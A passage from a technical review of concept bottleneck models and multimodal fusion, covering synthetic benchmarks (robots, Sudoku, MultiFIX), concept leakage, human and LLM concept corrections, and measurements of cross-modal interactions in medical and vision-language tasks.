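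In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) changed the images directly instead of using heat maps. Their artificial images have one, two, four or eight positions, each with a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the shape in one position doesn't help predict the shape in another. The team searched for changes outside a concept's position that would alter the concept's predicted value as much as possible. Although all the models had perfect concept accuracy, the predicted value changed by an average of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

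That search can produce images unlike any the model would normally see. Another test compared ordinary images in which the concept had the same value but other concepts differed. With eight positions, the largest change in the concept's predicted value averaged 0.06 once training included half of the possible combinations. Ordinary changes elsewhere in the image therefore mostly had little effect on the prediction, although carefully chosen changes could still make it wrong. As with the playing cards, training on more varied combinations helped.

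On real photographs, the team covered parts of the image and measured the average change in the predicted concept value:

| Dataset | Covering the concept's own region | Covering an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For the birds, which part was covered made almost no difference. Raman and colleagues suggest that the models predict a tail's colour from the head and body. Concept embedding models changed less on everyday objects, by 0.024 and 0.020, but this isn't clearly better, since they barely changed even when the concept itself disappeared.

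### What a few heat maps can establish

A survey cited in *XAI-TRIS* found that one in three papers on explainable AI evaluated its methods only with selected examples. A few heat maps that highlight a circle are weak evidence that a model detects circles if an edge filter would highlight the same circle. In the MultiFIX dataset, about a quarter of the images with a circle contain no other shape. If a heat map highlights the circle in one of these images, the model could be detecting circles specifically or shapes of any kind.

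Images with all three shapes are more useful. If a method picked one of the shapes at random, the chance that five independent heat maps would all peak on the circle is 1 in 243. This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the images before seeing the maps, because five good examples are easy to find among hundreds. A more direct test is to cover the circle, then the rectangle, and compare how much the image feature changes. Synthetic images make this easy, because the designer can generate the same image without the circle instead of covering it with an artificial patch.

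## Robots and Sudoku: benchmarks that vary one condition at a time

Researchers can vary a dataset one condition at a time, but few of the earlier experiments allow this. For example, MultiFIX's improvement on XOR between 2024 and 2025 remains unexplained because several conditions changed at once. Skirzyński and colleagues complain that earlier synthetic datasets for concept bottleneck models were ad hoc and gave researchers few settings to change.

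The robots and Sudoku benchmarks are both dataset generators. The robots benchmark represents decision support, in which a person corrects a model's concepts to reach a better decision. The Sudoku benchmark represents automation, in which a model handles the cases it predicts with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. The accompanying software package, *Concept Benchmark*, lets a researcher change the labelling rule, the list of concepts, the image resolution or the share of missing concept labels while keeping everything else the same. It can also describe the robots in text.

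### The robots and their rule

Each robot is a drawing of 32 × 32 pixels and belongs to one of two fictional types, Glorp or Drent. The robots differ in nine body parts: head, body, knees, elbows, antennae, ears, mouth, hands and feet. The main rule gives each robot a score, counting each feature as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5.

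The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding elbows lowers the score to −0.5, and the robot is then a Drent with 89% probability. Only 8% of robots have scores this close to zero, so a model that knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.

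This rule is a weighted sum, so a linear label predictor can represent it, unlike XOR. The difficulties come from the elbows and knees. Elbows affect the label but are missing from the list of concepts, so nobody can correct them. The concept detector only guesses at knees, which are listed but very hard to make out at this resolution.

We can calculate what these two obstacles should cost if each feature is present in half of the robots, independently of the others.

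| What the model has to go on | Accuracy in theory | Closest measured result |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 99% | – |
| The seven listed concepts | 93% | 92.0% (concept bottleneck model, after corrections) |
| The same without knees | 91% | 88% (black-box network) |
| The same with knees guessed at random | 84% | 84.5% (concept bottleneck model, before corrections) |

The black-box network learns to predict the label directly from the image, so it can ignore knees when they aren't visible. The concept bottleneck model has to rely on a guess about them, because its label predictor was trained on the true concept values, in which knees are informative. When a person supplies the true concepts, its accuracy rises from below the black box's to 4 points above it. Almost all of this gain comes from knees, since correcting at most one concept per robot raises accuracy to 91.8%. The remaining errors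 come mostly from the hidden elbows, which decide the label for about 16% of robots.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a restriction on the label predictor. Knees appear in both types of robot and the detector can't recognise them, so a practitioner might reasonably forbid the predictor from counting them against a Glorp, which sets their weight to zero. The restricted model is nearly as accurate as the original on the training data (91.5% against 93.0%), and it predicts test labels better before any corrections. But when a person corrects every concept, it gains only 1 or 2 points, while the original gains about 8 and ends up ahead. Someone who checked only accuracy before corrections would have approved a change that removes most of the benefit of human help.

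The package's default rule is different. Its description requires a Glorp to have knees, but its default weight for knees is negative, so comparing scores across versions requires first checking which rule produced the labels.

### A concept that is missing from the list

Robot feet come in ten types, five pointy and five flat. The training set contains only six of these types, while the test set contains all ten in equal numbers. The original concept list has one entry for feet, "pointy". In a second version, the team replaced that entry with six, one for each foot type in the training set. This imitates annotators who list what they see in a limited sample. For 40% of the test robots, all six entries are false, so the list doesn't show whether their feet are pointy.

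With this list, the concept bottleneck model scored 77.6% before corrections and 85.7% after them, about 2 points below the black box. With every concept corrected, it correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar ones. Under the rule, 77% is also the highest accuracy possible for a model given the other six concepts but not the foot shape. The missing concept therefore explains the whole shortfall on these robots, and neither a better label predictor nor more corrections could remove it.

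Some other designs pass image information to the label predictor without routing it through a named concept, so they could in principle recover the foot shape. Besides the concept embedding model, the team tested a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, and an energy-based model, which learns to detect concepts and predict labels jointly from one encoding of the image. The table shows accuracy before and after every uncertain concept was corrected.

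| Model | Complete list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% |

None of them beat the black box when the concept list was incomplete. The team knew which concept was missing, so it could look for that concept inside each model.

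The concept embedding model had encoded the foot shape but hardly used it. The team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict "pointy" or "flat" from the model's foot embeddings. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was right at least 99% of the time on other such robots. In four runs, a probe trained on familiar feet scored 90%, 58%, 48% and 30% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The model stores the shape of unfamiliar feet in a different form, so a label predictor trained only on familiar feet can't use it reliably.

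The probabilistic model's problem was with corrections. A correction replaces the information the model has drawn from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training adjusts the two vectors to match the concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, as with knees, the vectors end up nearly identical, so a correction discards information from the image and adds almost no information about whether the concept is present.

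This failure is easier to see under a second labelling rule, where a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The probabilistic model called every robot a Glorp, and correcting up to one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%. The same corrections raised the concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. Someone looking for the rare Drents would therefore gain little from correcting the probabilistic model.

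When the team trained the energy-based model without the part of the loss that teaches concepts, its accuracy before corrections rose by about 8 points over four runs. This shows that learning the concepts made the encoding less useful for predicting the label. It doesn't show that the missing foot types were the cause, because the team removed all concept learning at once. However, the model scored 87.3% with the complete list and 74.0% with the incomplete one, which makes that cause more likely.

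Concept embeddings handle a short list of concepts much better on photographs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept a random quarter of the concepts in a bird dataset and a tenth of those in an animal dataset.

| Model | Birds, full list | Birds, 25% of list | Animals, full list | Animals, 10% of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
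| Concept bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embeddings | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The two studies' results probably differ because of what was in the training data. The unlisted bird concepts still appear in the training photographs, so a model can learn how they relate to the species, whereas the unfamiliar robot feet appear only at test time.

The photographs reveal a similar weakness once the test images differ from the training images. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added speckled noise, corrections helped the concept embedding model much less. Even with every concept corrected, its vectors still carry information from the image, and the noise distorts that information. The team calls this leakage poisoning. Its proposed remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept's vector as

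fixed part + (1 − H) × part computed from the image,

where H is the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when it considers both values equally likely. Noisy images tend to make the model less certain, which reduces the influence of the distorted part. MixCEM gained more than the other embedding models from corrections on noisy images. The robots study did not include it, so we don't know whether it would help with unfamiliar feet.

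### Correcting a model with its own answers

Concept labels are expensive, so developers often use other AI models to supply them. Skirzyński and colleagues built three automated versions of the robots dataset. In the first, CLIP labels the twelve concepts of the incomplete list. In the second, a large language model (LLM) writes the concepts. The third uses single words that CLIP ranks by relevance.

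Corrections made the standard model worse with all three versions. After the team supplied the true values, its accuracy with CLIP's labels fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between the two types.

The likely cause is leakage through the concepts' numerical values. To check this, the team "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. A value of 0.6, for example, becomes a yes. The same concepts are still marked as present, so a model that relies only on the concepts should predict the same label as before. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections.

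| Source of concepts | Bottleneck, own answers | Bottleneck, true values | Embeddings, own answers | Embeddings, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Incomplete list | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| LLM-written | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

For the LLM-written concepts, the bottleneck model lost 7.8 points whether the team replaced the original numbers with the true answers or with the model's own answers. The loss therefore came from the replacement itself.

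A loss in this test doesn't always mean leakage in the strict sense. Correcting an automated concept sets its score to a fixed low or high value, so the label predictor also loses any legitimate information about how confident the detector was. The embedding model lost 16 points from its own answers even with the complete list, but true values then raised its score by 18 points, so it clearly also used what the concepts mean. Comparing the two kinds of correction is more informative than using either alone. Even this comparison is hard to interpret for the energy-based model, because a correction also makes it predict the label from the concepts instead of the image.

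The test can find leakage that an information measure misses. The leaking XOR model described earlier has zero leakage by the usual formula, but the test would expose it because rounding the model's values ruins its predictions. Published leakage scores can also mislead. The energy-based robots model scored almost zero on two measures from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, but only because it predicted the label from the image without using its concept values.

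The team then corrected models with true values on two real datasets. One contains skin images with seven concepts that clinicians annotated. The other is a subset of the bird photographs, with about 1,400 images of 25 species.

| Dataset and source of concepts | Before corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, human annotations | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin, CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human annotations | 39.6% | 70.6% |
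| Birds, CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On the skin images, correcting a few concepts hurt the CLIP-based model more than correcting many, and correcting up to two lowered its accuracy to 60.0%. The bird model with CLIP concepts started 45 points ahead of the one with human annotations and finished 26 points behind. These results come from a single training run, though the drop is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation.

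The pattern matches the robot results, so leakage is a plausible explanation. However, the team did not repeat the test with the models' own answers on either dataset, and the experiments did not rule out other explanations, such as a mismatch between CLIP's representation of a concept and the annotators' understanding of it. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) independently reports that recent models of this kind can bypass the bottleneck entirely.

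### An LLM and an expert with the same accuracy

Having people correct concepts is also expensive, so the team tested a small LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as a replacement and compared it with a simulated expert who labels each concept correctly 80% of the time. The LLM received higher-resolution images of the robots than the concept models did, and it also got about 80% of the concepts right. But its corrections gave the concept bottleneck model only 11% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the expert's gave 42%.

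The LLM guessed on knees, the concept that most often needs correcting, and was right half the time. To average 80% over the seven listed concepts, it must have been right about 85% of the time on the other six, which is better than the expert. But the concept model already recognised most of those. When the team swapped the two sets of answers on knees alone, the results swapped as well:

| Who answers | Accuracy with up to one correction per robot |
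|---|---|
| Nobody | 84.5% |
| Expert | 88.6% |
| LLM | 83.9% |
| LLM, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the LLM's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A more capable LLM might well recognise the knees, but a helper's value would still depend on how often it is right where the model is wrong, which an average over all concepts does not show.

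### How small errors grow in a 27-way AND

A Sudoku board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and the label is their AND. Each dataset has 1,000 boards, half of them valid, and each board's digits are in a different handwriting. The generator makes invalid boards by swapping or duplicating entries in valid ones.

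Suppose a model checks each condition with an error rate ε, independently of the others, and then applies the AND correctly. It accepts a valid board only if it gets all 27 conditions right, so the share of valid boards it wrongly rejects is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

| Error rate per condition | Valid boards rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 3% | 56% |

To reject fewer than 1% of valid boards, the model would need an error rate below 0.04% per condition. It is much less likely to misclassify an invalid board. Each invalid board breaks at least two conditions, and the model accepts it only if it misses all of them and raises no false alarm elsewhere. With an XOR of 27 concepts, any odd number of errors would flip the label, so a model with a 1% error rate per concept would be wrong on about 21% of boards, whatever their label.

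Skirzyński and colleagues measured the errors at two resolutions. The digits are legible at 50 pixels per cell and hard to read at 10.

| | 50 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Conditions judged correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with a wrong condition, if errors were independent | 50% | 89% |
| Boards with a wrong condition, measured | 25.4% | 58.7% |

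The measured shares are far below those calculated by assuming independent errors, because the errors occur in groups. A single misread digit can affect its row, column and block, so a board with any wrong condition has about three on average. The independence assumption is much more accurate for digits. If the model misread each of the 81 digits independently, 22% of boards at 50 pixels and 59% at 10 pixels would contain a misread digit, close to the measured shares of boards with a wrong condition. Such errors made about 20% of valid boards at 50 pixels and 56% at 10 pixels look invalid.

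### How much work each model can take over

A model that makes these errors can still be useful if it recognises the doubtful boards and leaves them to a person. The Sudoku experiment follows the approach of Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*. The model labels a board only when its confidence passes a threshold, which the team sets so that at least 99% of the labels it gives on a separate set of boards are correct. For the remaining boards, a person can verify individual conditions. The model asks first about conditions that it is unsure of and that would change its prediction most. In the robots and Sudoku study, each unverified condition receives the score

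q(1 − q) × |h₁ − h₀| / cost,

where q is the model's probability that the condition holds, and h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities of a valid board if the answer turns out to be yes or no.

The work saved is the share of boards that the model labels, minus the share of conditions that people have to verify. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | 50 px, no checks | 50 px, up to 3 checks per doubtful board | 10 px, no checks | 10 px, up to 3 checks per doubtful board |
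|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6% | – | 4.3% | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 79.8% | 81.9% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 72.5% | 80.5% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 34.5% | 54.0% |

The ranking of the four concept models is uncertain. Many standard errors are around 10 points. The team set the threshold using 200 boards, so a target of 99% allows at most two mistakes. In two of the ten runs, no threshold met the target for the energy-based model, and the team counted its saved work in those runs as zero. At a target of 90% and 50 pixels, all four models saved at least 98% of the work without any checks.

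The concept models' lead over the black box is far too large to be chance. According to the team, a concept model does better because it learns to detect each condition and separately learns how they combine, whereas the black box has to learn the whole rule at once. But the concept models also received 27 concept labels for each of the 600 training boards. In addition, the standard model's concept detector has the rows, columns and blocks built into its design, while the black box has to discover these groups in a 9 × 9 grid. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the benefit of using concepts. One could test this by giving the black box the same built-in groups but no concept labels.

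More checking doesn't always save more work. When people verified every condition of the doubtful boards at 50 pixels, the work saved by the concept bottleneck model fell to 74.5%. About 42% of the boards it had deferred remained undecided even with all 27 answers correct, because its label predictor had not learned the AND. It gave boards with two, three and four broken conditions average probabilities of 0.89, 0.77 and 0.54 of being valid, although the correct probability is zero. Each additional violation lowers the log-odds by roughly one, so the predictor behaves as if it were counting violations. A linear predictor can represent an AND, but this one was trained on only a few hundred boards, most of them probably with many violations, which provide little training signal for scoring a nearly valid board as clearly invalid.

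In cases like this, the designer already knows the rule and can write it into the model. The team tried this with up to 30% of the training labels flipped. The model with the built-in rule lost no accuracy, because it doesn't learn its rule from the labels. A learned label predictor lost about 5 points and the black box about 20.

### When a finding should carry over

Skirzyński and colleagues want their benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them. They argue that changing one factor at a time identifies the mechanism behind a result, and write, "When a real task shares that mechanism, we expect the finding to transfer." They expect the Sudoku findings to hold for document checking, where an application is valid only if it meets many conditions at once. They also warn that the specific accuracies and savings may be too optimistic, since real tasks are messier.

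The argument is strongest where the mechanism is arithmetic or logic. Chances of error compound across a form's 27 requirements just as they do on a Sudoku board, and no correction can supply a concept that isn't on the list. The size of the effect still depends on details that the benchmark fixes. Missing foot types reduced the robots model's performance so much because feet have the largest weight in the rule and 40% of test robots had unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the number of documents with at least one error depends on how strongly the errors cluster.

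Earlier results from Joren and colleagues on real images show what can happen when the task does not involve a long AND. The table gives the share of cases each model labelled when it had to be at least 90% confident.

| Task | Direct network | Concept model, no checks | Concept model, with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
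| Skin cancer | 0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |

On both bird tasks, the direct network covered more cases than the unaided concept model, the opposite of the Sudoku result. The bird results are consistent with the narrower finding that concepts help when the label requires many conditions to hold at once, but they contradict the broader claim that concept models automate more work in general.

For a new task, a developer therefore has to check whether the mechanism is present. The requirements for a document usually state whether all conditions must hold. Leakage is harder to see from outside, but developers can test for it on almost any real dataset by correcting a model with its own rounded answers, which requires ordinary labels but no concept annotations.

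## From toy rules to real data

In the AND and XOR tasks, the designer makes the label depend on both inputs, but in real data it may not. In 2024, Malafaia and colleagues applied MultiFIX to 1,000 real skin lesions, and the fused model did no better than one given only the image.

### Melanoma from an image and three facts about the patient

The cases come from the ISIC 2020 dataset, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. The table row lists the patient's age, the patient's sex and the lesion's location, and the label is whether the lesion is a melanoma. Nobody knows how many features this task needs, so the team tried one to five per modality.

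| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.806 ± 0.027 |
| Table only | 0.627 ± 0.039 |
| Fused, one feature per modality | 0.789 ± 0.048 |
| Fused, two features | 0.812 ± 0.040 |
| Fused, three features | 0.797 ± 0.034 |
| Fused, four features | 0.787 ± 0.040 |
| Fused, five features | 0.795 ± 0.042 |

The best fused model leads the image-only model by 0.006, far less than the variation between folds, and the other four fused models score lower than the image-only model. The formula recovered from the best model reduces to a single image feature and uses nothing from the table. The second image feature is nearly a copy of the first. The team concludes that combining the two data types added little here, and considers it an advantage of MultiFIX that the formula made this easy to see.

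Ha, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble*, describe the winning entry in the competition for which the dataset was released. They had far more data, about 58,000 images from three years of competitions. Their entry averages 18 networks, four of which also received patient data. They report that the image-only networks did better overall. On the final test set, those networks had an average AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.924 for the other four, but the networks also differed in size and image resolution.

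### A label that contains the patient's age

A year later, Malafaia and colleagues reported a clear benefit from fusion on 1,000 cases from the same dataset. But they had changed the label. They explain that fusion had brought only a marginal improvement on the original diagnosis, so they strengthened the label's dependence on the table to make the workings of MultiFIX easier to observe. The new label, which they describe as a melanoma risk factor, combines the diagnosis with an age threshold:

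| Melanoma | Over 60 | New label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 56% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 13% |
| Yes | No | 2 | 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 13% |

The label is 2 × melanoma + (age over 60), built the same way as the label in the four-class task with circles. The images, ages and diagnoses are real, but the designer chose the rule that combines them.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on the new label |
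|---|---|
| Image only | 0.541 ± 0.024 |
| Table only | 0.500 ± 0.000 |
| Fused, end-to-end | 0.763 ± 0.019 |
| Fused, sequential | 0.656 ± 0.060 |
| Fused, hybrid | 0.746 ± 0.093 |

The fused models lead by a wide margin because of how the team built the label. If the team had replaced "over 60" with "the patient's file number is even" and put that fact in the table, the table alone would again score about 0.5 and fusion would again win easily, but this would not show that diagnosing melanoma requires file numbers.

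The diagnosis was as hard to predict as before. An image network trained directly on the diagnosis scored 0.794, while a table network recognised "over 60" perfectly. A model that combined these two answers correctly would score about 0.79 on the new label, only slightly above the end-to-end model's 0.763. The rule also doesn't require the inputs to interact, because one model could report the diagnosis, another the age group, and a person could add the two numbers.

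The study does show that MultiFIX can find a threshold on a real variable without being told which variable matters. The best hybrid model scored 0.838 on its validation set, and its table feature was "age < 63", an inverted and slightly shifted version of the intended concept. (The printed fusion formula, 2I + T − 1, gives −1 for an older patient without melanoma. The truth table beside it fits 2I + 1 − T, so the printed version is probably a slip.)

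The image-only score of 0.541 is surprisingly high. As in the four-class toy task, a model that has learned only one of the two concepts can score at most 0.5, and one that gets the diagnosis right 79% of the time but guesses the age group would score about 0.40. The image network must therefore have learned something about age. If its errors on age and diagnosis were independent, it would have placed about 68% of patients in the right age group. This may partly explain the 2024 result, because a table adds little if the image already contains some of the same information.

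Labels can also depend on an input by accident. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) studied chest X-rays labeled from radiologists' written reports. A model that receives the report as an input is given the source of its label, and they found substantial circularity of this kind. To address this, they separately evaluated models that use only information available before the report, such as the doctor's stated reason for ordering the X-ray.

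### How often trained models combine their inputs

A fused model can beat both single-modality models just by adding up separate evidence from each input. An interaction is whatever remains in the model's output that no such sum can reproduce. Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced a way to remove interactions from a trained model in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020). They run the model on every pairing of a text with an image, including mismatched ones, and replace its score for each pair with

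average score for the text + average score for the image − overall average.

This is the closest approximation to the original scores, by squared error, that only adds a text score to an image score. The same calculation for perfect models of the toy tasks gives:

| Circle | x1 > x2 | XOR score | Without interactions | AND score | Without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
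| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

After this procedure, the XOR model can no longer predict the labels, but the AND model still gets every label right with a cut-off of 0.5. A model can therefore remain accurate after the procedure even when its task needs both inputs.

Hessel and Lee first checked two question-answering datasets whose designers had balanced them so that models would have to combine image and text. They then tested seven tasks built from social media posts that had not been balanced this way. The table shows both datasets and four of the seven tasks. The scores are accuracies, except for AUC on the Instagram task and F1 on the task about the relation between image and tweet.

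| Task | Best model | Without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0) | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Relation between a tweet and its image | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Intent of an Instagram post | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Popularity of a Reddit post | 64.2 | 64.1 |

The other three tasks changed by at most 0.4 points. On the sentiment task, a linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, scored 76.1, almost five points below the best model. Removing interactions did not eliminate the best model's gain, so the gain came from more flexible processing of each input separately. A researcher who compared only the two scores might wrongly credit it to interactions.

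These models are now old, and research on newer ones has looked mostly at benchmarks. It suggests that many test questions don't require both inputs. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models on 23 sets of multiple-choice questions about images, replacing either the image or the question with one from another example and measuring the remaining accuracy. Only four of the 23 benchmarks depended almost entirely on the combination of image and question. The models still scored 26 points above random guessing on GQA with the wrong image, and 41 points above random guessing on MMBench with the wrong question. Larger models did not consistently rely less on a single input, and Qwen3-VL, released in late 2025, showed the same kinds of bias.

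Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, asked five newer models to answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. They removed 40.7% of the questions because the models answered them correctly too often. Accuracy without images was 51.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. But both audits measure how people write test questions. The wording can give away the answer, or a language model may already know the fact.

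Evidence from medicine is closer to the MultiFIX setting. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, predicted the survival of 575 brain tumour patients from microscope slides and gene activity. They computed each model's output v with both inputs, with only one, and with neither, replacing missing inputs by their averages. Apart from a constant factor, the interaction is

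v(both) − v(slide) − v(genes) + v(neither),

which is zero for a model that only adds. It made up 3% to 5% of the output in all four fusion designs, compared with 99.7% on an artificial XOR task. Even a design that multiplies features of the two inputs reached only 3.7%, and the more accurate designs showed no more interaction than the simplest one.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The formula in the paper would give a pure XOR model only 33%, so the 99.7% must come from a different calculation. If the glioma figures follow the printed formula, the interaction's share would be up to about 10% on a scale where XOR scores 100%, which is still small. Swift and colleagues processed slides and genes with separately pretrained networks, and they leave open whether training the whole network together would reveal more interaction.

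Low interaction can also come from the training method. *InfMasking* (2026) introduces a method designed to make models combine modalities. With this method, the interaction share rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on the MUTE dataset and from 3.81% to 6.73% on MAMI. Each comparison used the same data, so the data alone can't explain the lower figures.

### Where a second input matters

Questions about images are the clearest case in which interactions matter. For a picture of a dog, the answer to "Is there a dog?" differs from the answer to "Is there a cat?", and both answers can change with the picture. The answer depends on whether the question and the picture match, which for two bits is the complement of XOR. POPE, one of the four benchmarks that depend on the combination, consists of such yes-or-no questions. Its answers are balanced, as they would be in a toy task, but people do ask such questions.

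Medical studies also report gains from a second input:

- *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports an accuracy of 88.6% from the image, 11.1% from the patient data and 92.6% from both.
- *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.632 from chest X-rays, 0.825 from health records and 0.835 from both.
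- In Shahid and Iqbal's study, the AUC was 0.694 with two X-ray images, 0.749 with the reason for the scan and 0.780 with both.
- In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), the best combination of X-rays and health records reached an AUC of 0.833, better than either input alone. A different fusion design reached only 0.776, so the choice of design mattered too.

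These results are good evidence that the 2024 melanoma result does not hold for medicine in general. They don't show that the inputs interact, because adding separate evidence could produce all the gains. The skin lesion result looks most like an interaction, since an input that is nearly useless alone adds four points. But a poorly trained table-only model would produce the same pattern. Removing the interactions from the fused model, as Hessel and Lee did, would help distinguish these explanations.

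Sometimes the most useful extra input is more data of the same kind. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* summarises a competition with over 900,000 lesion images, in which a model that used context from the same patient outperformed an earlier published approach. This would make sense if a mole is suspicious partly because it differs from the patient's other moles. That comparison is an interaction between images, so a test limited to interactions between an image and tabular data would miss it.

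### How toy data differ from real data

**Real concepts are rarely independent or balanced.** In the 2025 melanoma sample, half of the patients over 60 have a melanoma, compared with 22% of the others. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) also describes skin diseases that are more common in certain age groups, in one sex or on certain parts of the body. The original ISIC 2020 training data are even less balanced, since only 1.76% of the lesions are malignant.

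Imbalance weakens XOR as a test of whether a model combines its inputs. Suppose we replaced the 2025 label with "melanoma XOR over 60". The shares in the table above show what one input could then achieve:

| Rule that uses one concept | Share of 1s correct | Share of 0s correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if over 60 | 45% | 81% | 0.63 |
| Answer 1 if melanoma | 55% | 81% | 0.68 |

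A fused model could score 0.65, which looks well above chance, while ignoring one of its inputs. The first rule also scores 0.63 when used to predict melanoma itself, almost the same as the 2024 table-only model. That model may have learned little more than an age threshold, which fits the team's observation that its table features relied mainly on age.

**Real concept lists are incomplete.** The circle and the comparison of x1 and x2 fully determine the toy label, but concept models for the bird photographs usually learn 112 of the 312 recorded attributes. A later benchmark, SUB, alters 32 attributes of these birds. Only 17 of those are among the usual 112, so a standard model has no output for the other 15.

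**Real labels and rules are noisy.** Pathologists confirmed every melanoma in the ISIC data, but some benign labels rest only on expert agreement or on watching the lesion over time, so the benign labels are probably wrong more often. SUB checked 17 attributes in the bird data and found that only 57.5% of the labels on individual photographs agree with the list for the species. Test questions have errors too. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of twelve models ever answered correctly, and human reviewers found a defect in 27.8% of them.

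**Real concepts are hard to see.** MultiFIX's image network recognised circles with a balanced accuracy of 0.982 in the 2024 XOR task. With the same number of examples and the same image size, it reached only about 0.8 on melanoma. Poor recognition also makes an interaction harder to detect. If two detectors are each right 79.4% of the time and make independent errors, a model that applies XOR perfectly to their answers is right only

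0.794² + 0.206² = 67%

of the time. Hessel and Lee suggest that weak processing of each input could be one reason why models fail to learn interactions.

A designer can reproduce this difficulty. In their first four-class task, Malafaia and colleagues shrank the images of stars and squares. A network trained directly to tell the shapes apart scored perfectly at 50 × 50 pixels, scored 0.825 at 25 × 25 and performed close to chance at 10 × 10. They also added noise to the table, which lowered the table network's score from 0.980 to 0.475. Fusion still helped as long as the added modality had some predictive value of its own.

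### Birds with one altered attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) combines realistic images with the control of a toy task. The researchers used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They wanted to know whether a concept model identifies the crown's colour from the image or infers it from the species. Ordinary bird photographs can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because concept models typically learn the same list of attributes for every bird of a species.

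Given such requests, image generators tend to draw a normal blue jay. The team therefore generated two pictures together, one of a blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Both started from the same random noise, and the method averaged their similar parts, strongly at first and less as the pictures took shape. The team used another AI model to check whether the attribute had changed, and kept the 50 most convincing of the 500 pictures for each combination. People then reviewed a sample and judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

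| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly absent | Concept accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
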